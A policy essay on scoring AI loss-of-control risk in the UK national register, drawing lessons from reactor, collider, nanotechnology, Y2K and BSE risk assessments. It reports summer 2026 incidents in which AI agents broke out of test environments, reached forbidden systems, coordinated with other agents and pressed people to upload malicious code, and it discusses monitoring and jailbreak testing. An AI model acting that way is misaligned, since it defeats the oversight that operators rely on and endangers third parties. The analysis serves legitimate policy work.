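One good reason to be wary of an AI entry is that officials already plan for consequences that different causes share. A hospital that loses its computers needs paper records, spare staff and somewhere to send patients, whether the cause was a faulty update or an AI agent. The "digital resilience failure" entry already covers a mass outage. This is a strong argument against asking hospitals for a separate AI plan, but it has little bearing on the work of people who have to stop the cause.

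Scoring the risk would be a problem because the forecasts are uncertain. In a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, AISI wrote that how far AI will speed up its own development is "highly uncertain" (quoted in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The risk's owner could record low confidence and draw long uncertainty lines, but most readers would remember the dot marking the score, as planners had remembered the 200 deaths in the new-disease scenario.

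It's also unclear how much attention an entry would bring. BCI found that only just over 40 per cent of organisations use national or industry risk registers when they scan for threats. Its members put AI among their main concerns for the next five to ten years, although the register has no score for it. Pandemics are at the top of the register, but only 3.4 per cent of members called them a top concern. News coverage may therefore matter more to businesses than the register does. An entry would probably have more effect inside government, where it would give one department responsibility for the scenario.

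### The incidents of summer 2026

On 7 September, eight weeks after the register came out, Narayan (2026), by then the minister for AI, described several real incidents in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had disclosed the incidents. In each, people had given an AI agent a task and left it alone for hours or days.

One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Some agents reached real-world systems they were not supposed to reach. Others set up channels to coordinate with other agents, in one case hundreds of them over several days. Some tried to get real people to do things the agents' operators had not intended, such as uploading malicious code.

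Narayan also described circumstances that make the incidents less alarming. All of them happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and AISI had intentionally given its agents internet access. Some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept operating on that assumption after they reached the real internet. Existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

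Supporters of an acute entry can point out that these incidents were discrete events, as the definition requires, and that they give risk owners a precedent, which they usually lack. The incidents also fit badly into the existing categories of attack and accident, since no person intended the break-ins and few accidents involve finding and exploiting an unknown flaw.

Narayan added that in every incident the affected organisations had met the cyber security standards that applied to them. This weakens the reassurance, because whoever ran the agents was mainly responsible for the security practice that would have prevented the incidents, so a company that follows all the rules can still be harmed by somebody else's test.

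Opponents can reply that the statement mentions no injuries, failed services or large financial losses. In Apollo Research's terms, the incidents look like deviations. The summer's events would score near the bottom of the impact scale, and several bad weeks in laboratories are weak evidence for a scenario in which people cannot regain control.

The incidents do let an owner split the likelihood into two parts that can be argued about separately. Let *N* be the number of times in five years that an agent escapes its limits, and *q* the chance that any one escape becomes a national emergency. If the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one emergency is

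$$P = 1-(1-q)^N$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are three escapes a year, or 15 in five years. Alternatively, suppose there are three in the first year and the number doubles every year, which makes 93:

| Escapes in five years | If 1 in 200 becomes an emergency | If 1 in 2,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.2% (score 4) | 0.7% (score 2) |
| 93 | 37% (score 5) | 4.5% (score 3) |

This shows what people disagree about, but it does not settle the score, because the result still ranges from 2 to 5. People who think better security will stop most escapes expect a low *N*, and people who think more capable agents will do more damage when they escape expect *q* to rise over the period. Officials could count *N* if companies told them about every escape, but they have little evidence about *q* except near misses.

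The government allocated money before there was a score. The September statement included £115 million for two programmes, one on the biological risks of AI and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents with AI agents. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explicitly mentioned loss of control, and ministers began to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. If the Cabinet Office asked for an acute entry, a risk owner could draw most of the material from the technology department's scenarios, the new response programme and any future reports of escapes.

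## How earlier technological risks were assessed

An official who scored the risk of losing control of AI would have to put a number on something that has never happened. Scientists and governments have faced the same problem with nuclear reactors, particle colliders, self-replicating nanotechnology and the Year 2000 computer bug. Enough time has passed to compare their judgements with what followed.

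### Reactor accidents

By March 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a major power-plant accident was and how much harm it would do, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). There was no record of such accidents to count, so Rasmussen's team used fault trees. An analyst builds a fault tree by starting with the disaster and working back through the failures that could cause it, until reaching parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves. Combining those rates gives a probability for the disaster.

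Analysts make mistakes most easily when they combine the probabilities of individual failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor overheats only if two pumps both fail, and each fails on 1 occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 occasion in 10,000. But if a single cause, such as a maintenance error, disables both pumps on 1 occasion in 1,000, both fail on about 1 occasion in 900. An analyst who missed the shared cause would underestimate the risk by a factor of eleven, even with perfect data on each pump.

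The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and cost $3 million. According to the NRC's own history, some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until 1975, wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000. Its executive summary sounded much more certain. It put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteor strike.

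Critics disagreed about whether the risk estimates were too low or too high. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 1977 that Rasmussen had probably underestimated both the likelihood and the consequences of an accident. The anti-nuclear group WISE International complains that the analysis assumed that every reactor was built exactly as designed and that parts did not degrade with age. The electricity industry's research institute thought the figures were most likely quite pessimistic, and calculated in the *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that they could be too optimistic by a factor of 4 at most.

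After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the executive summary, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the fault-tree method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said the group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that "they greatly understated the uncertainty". On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also told its staff to use the method cautiously, an instruction that one senior official recalled "had a chilling effect on the staff".

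Ten weeks later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut the flow of cooling water. Very little radiation escaped. The accident embarrassed people who had quoted the executive summary, but it supported Rasmussen's analysis. His team had found that small leaks, ordinary malfunctions and human error, the causes of this accident, contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, on which regulators had concentrated. The NRC returned to fault trees afterwards and still uses them.

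These estimates can now be checked roughly against operating experience. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, five times Rasmussen's central estimate but within the upper bound. If the Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident, because one tsunami caused all three, the rate is about three times the central estimate. The ratio therefore exceeds the industry institute's limit of 4 only if they are counted separately. These ratios are unreliable because Rasmussen's team studied only two American reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. Lewis's verdict, that the central figure was about the right size but far less certain than the summary implied, has held up best.

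### Particle colliders

In 1999, some people worried that the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a lump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that, on some theories, would convert everything it touched into more strange matter and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars.

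The comparison with cosmic rays was imperfect, because debris from a cosmic ray flies off at great speed, while a collider could leave slow debris that had time to do harm. One group therefore calculated how often cosmic rays would collide with each other in open space and leave slow lumps that ended up inside stars. Such stars would explode, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how often this can happen. The group estimated the risk at below 2 in a billion per year of running the collider, and Brookhaven switched it on in 2000.

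Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the argument was meant to establish.

The collider's safety report did contain a mistake, in its reasoning rather than its arithmetic. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if planets are often destroyed. They based their own estimate on the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, observers would most likely live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, a smaller risk than the safety report had implied. By then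 the collider had been running for five years on the faulty argument.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised fears that it would create black holes that could consume the Earth. Giddings and Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments, each of which would hold even if the previous ones failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

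The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider's safety published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of a chance below $10^{-40}$. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low. Opponents sued in Hawaii and in Europe, but judges declined to stop the project, and the collider has run since 2009, with long breaks, without a disaster. That record is weak evidence about the size of the risk, since it would be almost as likely if the annual chance of disaster had been one in a million.

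### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this problem into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can only give $P(X\mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning holds. A minister needs $P(X)$, the chance of catastrophe all told:

$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A)$$

Take a report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Then

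$$P(X)=0.999\times 10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}$$

which is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the second term, so more precision in the original calculation would barely change the answer.

The chance that a scientific paper contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

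An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory of his time did not include radioactive heating. The American designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

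A flaw in a risk assessment could mean that the risk is higher or lower than reported, but when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action that cannot be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that the method was wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million.

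The weak point is $P(X\mid\neg A)$, the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, and the answer depends on it heavily:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Result if a flaw means a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster | Result if a flaw means a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 90 million |
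| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 900 million |

The Brookhaven case shows that a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is flawed. If a safety argument fails, the estimated probability of disaster returns to what it was before the argument was made. A physicist who already thought strange matter unlikely would therefore still assign disaster a low probability. Ord and colleagues would answer that such a low estimate needs its own argument.

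The formula matters for the UK's practice of leaving out risks with an annual chance below 1 in 100,000. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a department calculates a chance of 1 in 10 million, but its method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the event would have a 2 per cent chance if it were. The overall chance is then about 1 in 50,000, so the risk belongs on the list. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, objected to the threshold on similar grounds, arguing that officials have to exclude risks based on estimates that are themselves extremely speculative.

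### Self-replicating nanotechnology

Nobody estimated the probability of grey goo, the idea that self-copying, molecule-sized machines might run out of control and consume all living things. The American engineer Eric Drexler had introduced it in *Engines of Creation* (1986). British officials paid it little attention until 2003, when Prince Charles asked questions about nanotechnology and newspapers ran headlines about the end of the world. That summer the government commissioned the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the whole field.

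The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) records that many participants at a workshop for the nanotechnology review thought self-replicating nanorobots were "likely to be physically impossible". The final report, published in July 2004, found no evidence in peer-reviewed research that such machines could be built. It focused instead on the danger from particles small enough to behave in unfamiliar ways inside the body. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, with new safety tests. It also recommended a ban on using loose nanoparticles to clean up pollution until more was known, which The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) reported as a ban on making them.

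Not everyone agreed that the machines were impossible. According to the Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?*, Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, had written that grey goo breaks no known physical law. Drexler had by then changed his emphasis. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that runaway replicators were possible in theory but that factories would not need them. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler concluded that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering.

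These reasons for not worrying call for different policies. A government can ignore the machines if it believes they are impossible, but if it accepts Drexler's reason, it should check periodically whether an army or a company has found a motive to build them.

More than twenty years later, nobody has built a runaway replicator, and the decision to concentrate on particles looks sound. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic. But the government was slow to act on the advice about particles, and in 2007 its own scientific advisory council criticised how little it was spending on toxicity research.

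### The Year 2000 bug

Engineers knew what caused the Year 2000 bug and when it would take effect. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. But nobody knew how many important systems would fail or whether the failures would spread. Edward Yardeni, a prominent Wall Street economist, put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70 per cent, while sceptics expected only minor errors, such as wrong dates on invoices.

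Governments mostly prepared for the Y2K bug as though Ed Yardeni, an economist who forecast that it would probably cause a recession, might be right. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, and estimates for the world usually range from $300 billion to $600 billion. The British government set up Action 2000, which published ratings of how ready the power, water and other essential services were.

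The millennium bug caused very little disruption at midnight on 1 January 2000. For some hours the Pentagon could not use a system that processed satellite intelligence, and radiation monitors at a Japanese nuclear plant failed without consequences. The worst British case came to light months later. A hospital computer in Sheffield had miscalculated pregnant women's ages and given more than 150 of them the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome. Two had abortions, and four who had been told they were at low risk gave birth to babies with the condition.

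People have argued since 2000 about whether the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug prevented a disaster or was wasted. A US Senate committee concluded in February 2000 that the work had averted a crisis. The Australian economist John Quiggin noted that countries such as Italy and South Korea, along with many schools and small firms, had done almost nothing and fared about as well as everyone else. On this view, most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Engineers who did the work reply that they fixed faults that would have stopped real systems, and that latecomers used software that suppliers had already corrected for all their customers.

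Both could be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the bug would have cost each country £100 million, suppliers' corrections prevent £80 million of that everywhere, and a national checking programme prevents another £15 million. A country that runs the programme loses £5 million, and one that does not loses £20 million. Comparing the two countries gives a fair estimate of the programme's value but does not measure the £80 million saved by suppliers' corrections, because both countries had the corrected software.

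Quiggin's evidence strongly suggests that much of the local checking for the Y2K bug was unnecessary, but it gives little reason to think the bug was harmless. The repairs to widely used software were probably worth the money. Much of the remaining work probably wasn't, but no country left its core systems unrepaired, so there is no baseline for judging the whole effort.

### The Blackett Review

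The British government asked for general advice on such risks in 2010, the year ash from an Icelandic volcano grounded much of Europe's air traffic. It added volcanic ash to the national assessment only in 2012, although Hilton notes ample evidence from eruptions in the 1700s. In 2011 a House of Commons committee wanted the chief scientific adviser to approve the science before the assessment was signed off, and a new independent committee to review it, according to the UK Parliament's *Scientific evidence report published* (2011).

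The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence commissioned the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012). A Blackett Review is a short study in which a panel of outside experts answers a scientific question for government. This panel, which included the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the volcanologist Willy Aspinall, warned that experts often reject evidence of a danger because their professional community considers the danger too improbable, and that experts can also be surprised within their own field. Geologists had not thought that the part of the fault that ruptured off Japan in 2011 could produce such a large earthquake.

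The panel made eleven recommendations, seven for all departments and four for the Cabinet Office. Several ask for more outside expertise, better warning systems or better communication, which few officials would oppose. Those that would change an assessment are easier to check:

| Recommendation in 2012 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Have more outside experts examine the national assessment | Owners consulted outside experts for the 2016 and 2019 editions, and the chief scientific adviser cleared both |
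| Consider extra methods for judging likelihood and impact | By 2019 owners rated their confidence in each score; the public register now has uncertainty lines |
| Consider linked and compounding risks | In 2021 the House of Lords committee found that the process still failed to account for them; the 2026 register has 8 linked scenarios |
| Review near misses, in which a serious risk almost materialises | Ministers began to look at reporting AI near misses in October 2026 |
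| Balance resources between improbable, severe risks and others | In 2021 the same committee found a bias against improbable, severe risks |

The Cabinet Office (2023) described the practices of 2016 and 2019 in evidence to the Covid-19 inquiry. It is hard to say how much the panel influenced these practices, since the Commons committee had already asked for the chief scientist's approval. In 2021 Hilton was still urging officials to adopt one of the panel's ideas, a numerical probability with a separate score for the quality of the evidence. The bands and uncertainty lines in today's public register are fairly close to that idea.

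The panel thought planners should look five years ahead and keep the next twenty or thirty in mind, but the 2019 assessment shortened the outlook to two years for every risk. Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that with a two-year horizon "you get the wrong answer". Officials have since returned to five years for non-malicious risks.

The UK did not adopt the most interesting proposals. One was the "Italian flag", a bar with a green section for evidence in favour of a claim, a red section for evidence against it, and a white section for what is unknown. It is similar to the interval CSET has suggested for AI. Another was a scheme by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn that sorts risks into six classes named after Greek myths, using nine indicators such as how long the damage lasts and whether it can be reversed. Reactors fall into the "Damocles" class,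 for severe but unlikely harms. The "Pythia" class is for risks where both the probability and the size of the harm are highly uncertain. Disputed AI forecasts fit there better than anywhere on the UK matrix. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of the scheme.

In 2014 the chief scientific adviser's annual report included a chapter by Beckstead and Ord, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, which urged policymakers to take account of improbable risks that could end humanity prematurely. The chapter did not represent government policy.

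The near miss that preceded the Three Mile Island accident deserved a faster response. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

### How far AI resembles these cases

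Of these technologies, AI is most like nuclear reactors. Developers rely on several layers of protection, such as training, monitoring and isolated test environments. Multiplying the layers' failure rates together gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent. If a developer uses one AI model to monitor another and trained both in the same way, they may fail for the same reason, like the two pumps. The escapes of summer 2026 could be the kind of warning for AI that Davis-Besse was for reactors, if the details are passed on.

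The assessors in both fields also have something at stake. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission wanted reassurance about an industry they promoted, Mangano worked at the laboratory that was building the collider, and companies that sell AI hold much of the best evidence about it.

The grey goo case is a weaker guide to AI risk than it looks, because Drexler's reassurance rested on nobody having a reason to build a runaway replicator. Companies have strong reasons to build AI that works alone for long periods, and copying software requires no new chemistry, only access to computers. An adviser who calls loss of control implausible should therefore specify whether they mean that AI would lack the ability or that people would prevent it.

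AI also has no counterpart to the cosmic-ray evidence. Physicists could point to similar collisions that had already occurred countless times in nature, but there has never been a machine more capable than people. The nearest precedent, which worried forecasters cite, is what happened to other species when humans arrived.

The disputed estimates for AI are much larger than those for colliders. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the complaint that a tiny chance of a huge disaster could justify anything by arguing that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster "are very far from tiny". It compares the AI case to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. Like AI forecasters, those engineers had no large trials to draw on. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that managers put the chance of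 losing a shuttle near 1 in 100,000, while engineers said about 1 in 100. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The argument-error formula still applies to AI, but it affects the two camps very differently. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent and the worried group put it at 20 per cent. Suppose each side grants a 10 per cent chance that its own reasoning is wrong and the other side's estimate is right:

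$$\text{sceptics: } 0.9\times 0.12+0.1\times 20\approx 2.1\ \text{per cent}$$

$$\text{worried group: } 0.9\times 20+0.1\times 0.12\approx 18\ \text{per cent}$$

Giving the other side's forecast a 10 per cent weight multiplies the sceptics' figure by about 18 and cuts the worried group's by a tenth. A sceptic can fairly question that weight, and at 1 per cent the sceptics' figure would be only 0.32 per cent. With either weight, the UK score would stay at 1 if the risk were spread evenly to 2100, because the lowest band covers everything below 0.2 per cent over five years. An official could therefore accept the whole argument without changing the risk's position on the matrix.

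Precautions against the Year 2000 bug worked, and governments were then accused of wasting money on them. Ministers who pay for AI safeguards and then see no disaster will face the same accusation, without a fixed date after which everyone can agree that the danger has passed. Comparing countries may not show whether the spending was needed, because a few developers supply most of the leading models and one company's repair could protect every country that uses its systems, including those that spent nothing. Officials could make the dispute easier to settle by writing down now which failures they expect if nobody acts, and later counting how many of those failures the safeguards catch.

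## How scientific advisers report uncertainty to ministers

Ministers usually rely on others to tell them what a risk assessment concludes and how far to trust it, and the caveats can get lost on the way. British officials learned this from BSE, or mad cow disease, when a cautious judgement about the danger to people turned into a promise that beef was safe. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister about a danger on which it described itself as highly uncertain.

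### Who advises British ministers

The government chief scientific adviser heads the Government Office for Science and advises the prime minister and the cabinet. Most departments also have their own chief scientific adviser, who checks the evidence behind their policies. Standing committees of outside experts answer departments' questions on subjects from dangerous pathogens to illegal drugs. In an emergency the government calls together the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government chief scientific adviser usually chairs, and stands it down afterwards.

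The AI Security Institute produces much of its own evidence by testing AI models, often before companies release them. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which makes it part of the civil service.

Each adviser can answer some questions about AI and has to leave others to ministers:

| Adviser | A question it could answer | A question for ministers |
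|---|---|---|
| Chief scientific adviser | How strong is the evidence across all the relevant fields? | How much should the country spend on an unlikely disaster? |
| Departmental adviser | Could hospitals run for a week without a given AI system? | Should hospitals depend on it? |
| Standing committee | Which test results would count as a warning sign? | How much danger should the public accept? |
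| SAGE | Which shutdown would stop a rogue AI agent? | Is stopping it worth cutting off services that people need? |
| AISI | Can a model carry out a particular cyberattack? | Should the company be free to sell it? |

SAGE's work on the Fukushima accident in March 2011 shows how scientific advice can differ from the government's advice to the public. John Beddington, then chief scientific adviser, told Britons in Tokyo that they would not need to leave because of radiation, even in a reasonable worst case. The Foreign Office still told them to consider leaving, partly because it also had to weigh the risk that supplies, transport and power might fail.

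Sometimes ministers make the value judgement in advance. The health secretary must generally carry out vaccination recommendations that he or she has requested from the expert committee on vaccines, provided that the vaccine passes a cost-effectiveness test. The committee can apply that test because somebody has already decided how much a year of healthy life is worth. No such figure exists for AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's rules on AI. The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks, which AISI could not do by testing more models.

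### Washington and Brussels

The American president's science adviser usually runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and normally leaves with the president. The British adviser is a civil servant who stays when governments change, as Patrick Vallance did under four prime ministers between 2018 and 2023. American officials can also commission reports from the National Academies, a private non-profit whose committees may publish dissents. The Commerce Department has a centre for testing AI models.

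The European Commission had a single chief scientific adviser, the Scottish biologist Anne Glover, from 2012 to 2014. Greenpeace and other campaign groups asked the incoming president to scrap the post, arguing that it concentrated too much influence in one person. They also disliked Glover's support for genetically modified crops. The Commission let the post lapse and then appointed a group of seven advisers. The EU has set up a separate scientific panel for AI. The panel can alert regulators to dangerous models, and its members must be independent of AI companies.

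### From "most unlikely" to "safe"

British government vets identified BSE in cattle in November 1986. In 1988 ministers asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, whether it threatened people. None of the four specialised in the group of brain diseases that includes BSE. In their report of February 1989, they judged it "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health. They reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease that British sheep had carried for more than two centuries with no sign that people could catch it. They added that if they were wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

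Their estimate was therefore only as good as the comparison with scrapie. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of harm to people was 1 in 1,000 if BSE behaved like scrapie and 1 in 4 if it did not, and that there was a 20 per cent chance that it did not. The overall chance would be

$$0.8\times 0.001+0.2\times 0.25\approx 0.05$$

or about 5 per cent. A minister told only about the first figure would have thought the danger fifty times smaller.

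In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat had died of a similar brain disease, which suggested BSE might infect species that scrapie did not. That month the chief medical officer said everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that BSE was the most likely explanation for a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain condition, in ten young people. The new form has killed 178 people in the UK.

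Lord Phillips's public inquiry into BSE, which reported in October 2000, found that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist reaction, but the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. They and their officials had kept citing Southwood's report as if it settled the matter, after losing sight of its warning. In 1989 the government had banned the riskiest cattle organs from human food, but because it presented the ban as a precaution against a remote danger, slaughterhouses and inspectors did not apply it rigorously enough.

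In 1997, before Phillips finished, chief scientific adviser Robert May issued guidelines in which he told departments to consult a wide range of experts early, publish the advice and be open about uncertainty. Phillips added that departments should keep enough expertise of their own to question a committee's advice, and that ministers should trust the public to respond rationally to openness. A code of practice for scientific advisory committees followed in 2001. Under the code, members have to declare their interests, and committees should report significant differences of opinion instead of pressing for unanimity.

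The code applies to committees of outside experts. AISI is a directorate, so it is unclear whether anything requires its directors to include a minority view when they write to the prime minister.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They thought recursive self-improvement had come closer in recent months, but were highly uncertain how far it would go.

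They also told the prime minister that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). This is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it also makes the forecast hard to test, because a year without such evidence would not count against it.

The letter included at least one measurement. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Over the register's two-year window for malicious risks, an eight-month doubling multiplies task length by 8, and a five-month doubling multiplies it by

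$$2^{24/5}\approx 28$$

An official who scored AI-assisted hacking on the older trend would probably have scored it too low.

The directors were blunter about safety methods. They wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Some of the evidence had been public for a while. The time AISI's testers took to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of AISI's first report on trends in AI. The testers could still get past the safeguards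 of every system to some extent, but the government added that "huge strides are being made". The longer time is progress, but it gives little protection against a patient attacker, and the directors' wording conveys this better than the announcement did.

During the BSE crisis, ministers said there was no evidence that beef was dangerous. AISI said there was no reliable evidence that safety methods would be good enough. When little is known about a danger, both kinds of statement can be true of it. Laboratory results can't settle which one to act on, because that depends on who should have to prove their case.

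### How likely, and how sure

The letter's main judgement, on whether AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, begins "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" and then says what AI "could" do. "Could" is not on the probability yardstick and covers almost any probability above zero. "Highly uncertain" describes confidence, so the sentence breaks the American intelligence rule against mixing confidence with likelihood. Within a five-year period, one reader might take the judgement to mean a 2 per cent chance, which scores 3 on the register's scale, and another a 60 per cent chance, which scores 5.

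AISI's findings have sometimes reached Parliament in firmer language. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that AISI had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities and that continued growth was "almost certain", which means at least 95 per cent on the yardstick. So the vagueness in November probably reflected doubt about the consequences rather than a habit of avoiding commitment.

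There is a decent case for leaving out a percentage, because AISI has no record of such events to work from and newspapers would have printed the number without its caveats. But a wide range, or the probability below which the directors would not have written, would have given Burnham more information than "could".

The passages that Burnham read out and journalists quoted also record no dissent. The letter came from two people on behalf of a whole institute. Its subject divides the field, so it would be surprising if all the institute's researchers agreed. A sentence on what any doubters inside AISI thought, and why, would have helped.

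### What publication changed

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and, on 30 November, the day after it arrived, he read parts of it to MPs. Byrne's transcript and the press reports show that he read out both statements of uncertainty. This was an improvement on the BSE years, when ministers' public statements omitted the caveat. But Burnham also said, in his own stronger words, that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", and that phrase made the headlines.

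The Prime Minister's Office published its version, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), at 3.14 pm, and the letter went online at 3.24 pm. Some foreign coverage left out the caveat altogether. The Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten stated, in the line under the headline of Fischer-Nielsen's *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (2026), that a breakthrough had accelerated AI and that the people behind it risked losing control.

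Publishing evidence does not guarantee that people will remember it, as the public warning in Southwood's report showed. But publication lets outsiders catch a minister who exaggerates, and the AI Security Institute made this easier by issuing a background paper, *Technical primer*, the same day. *Technical primer* explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that AI progress could slow down as well as speed up. It also discusses what evidence would help governments track that progress. Anyone who thought "tipping point" overstated the case could quote the government's own institute.

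It is harder to say whether the letter changed policy. On the same day, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and four principles for an international agreement, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and misuse. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee of MPs behind *Guardrails for growth*, noted that the report had set out many of the same principles twelve days earlier. Ministers had also committed money for AI incidents in September. The letter gave Burnham a reason to speak that day, but most of what he announced must have been in preparation before it reached him.

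### Where the chief scientific adviser fits

The directors wrote directly to the prime minister, whereas the chief scientific adviser contributes to AI assessment more slowly and broadly. The adviser's office drew up the AI scenarios and helped to write the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, and earlier advisers approved the national risk assessment. If an AI incident became an emergency, the adviser would normally chair SAGE, and AISI would presumably supply much of its evidence.

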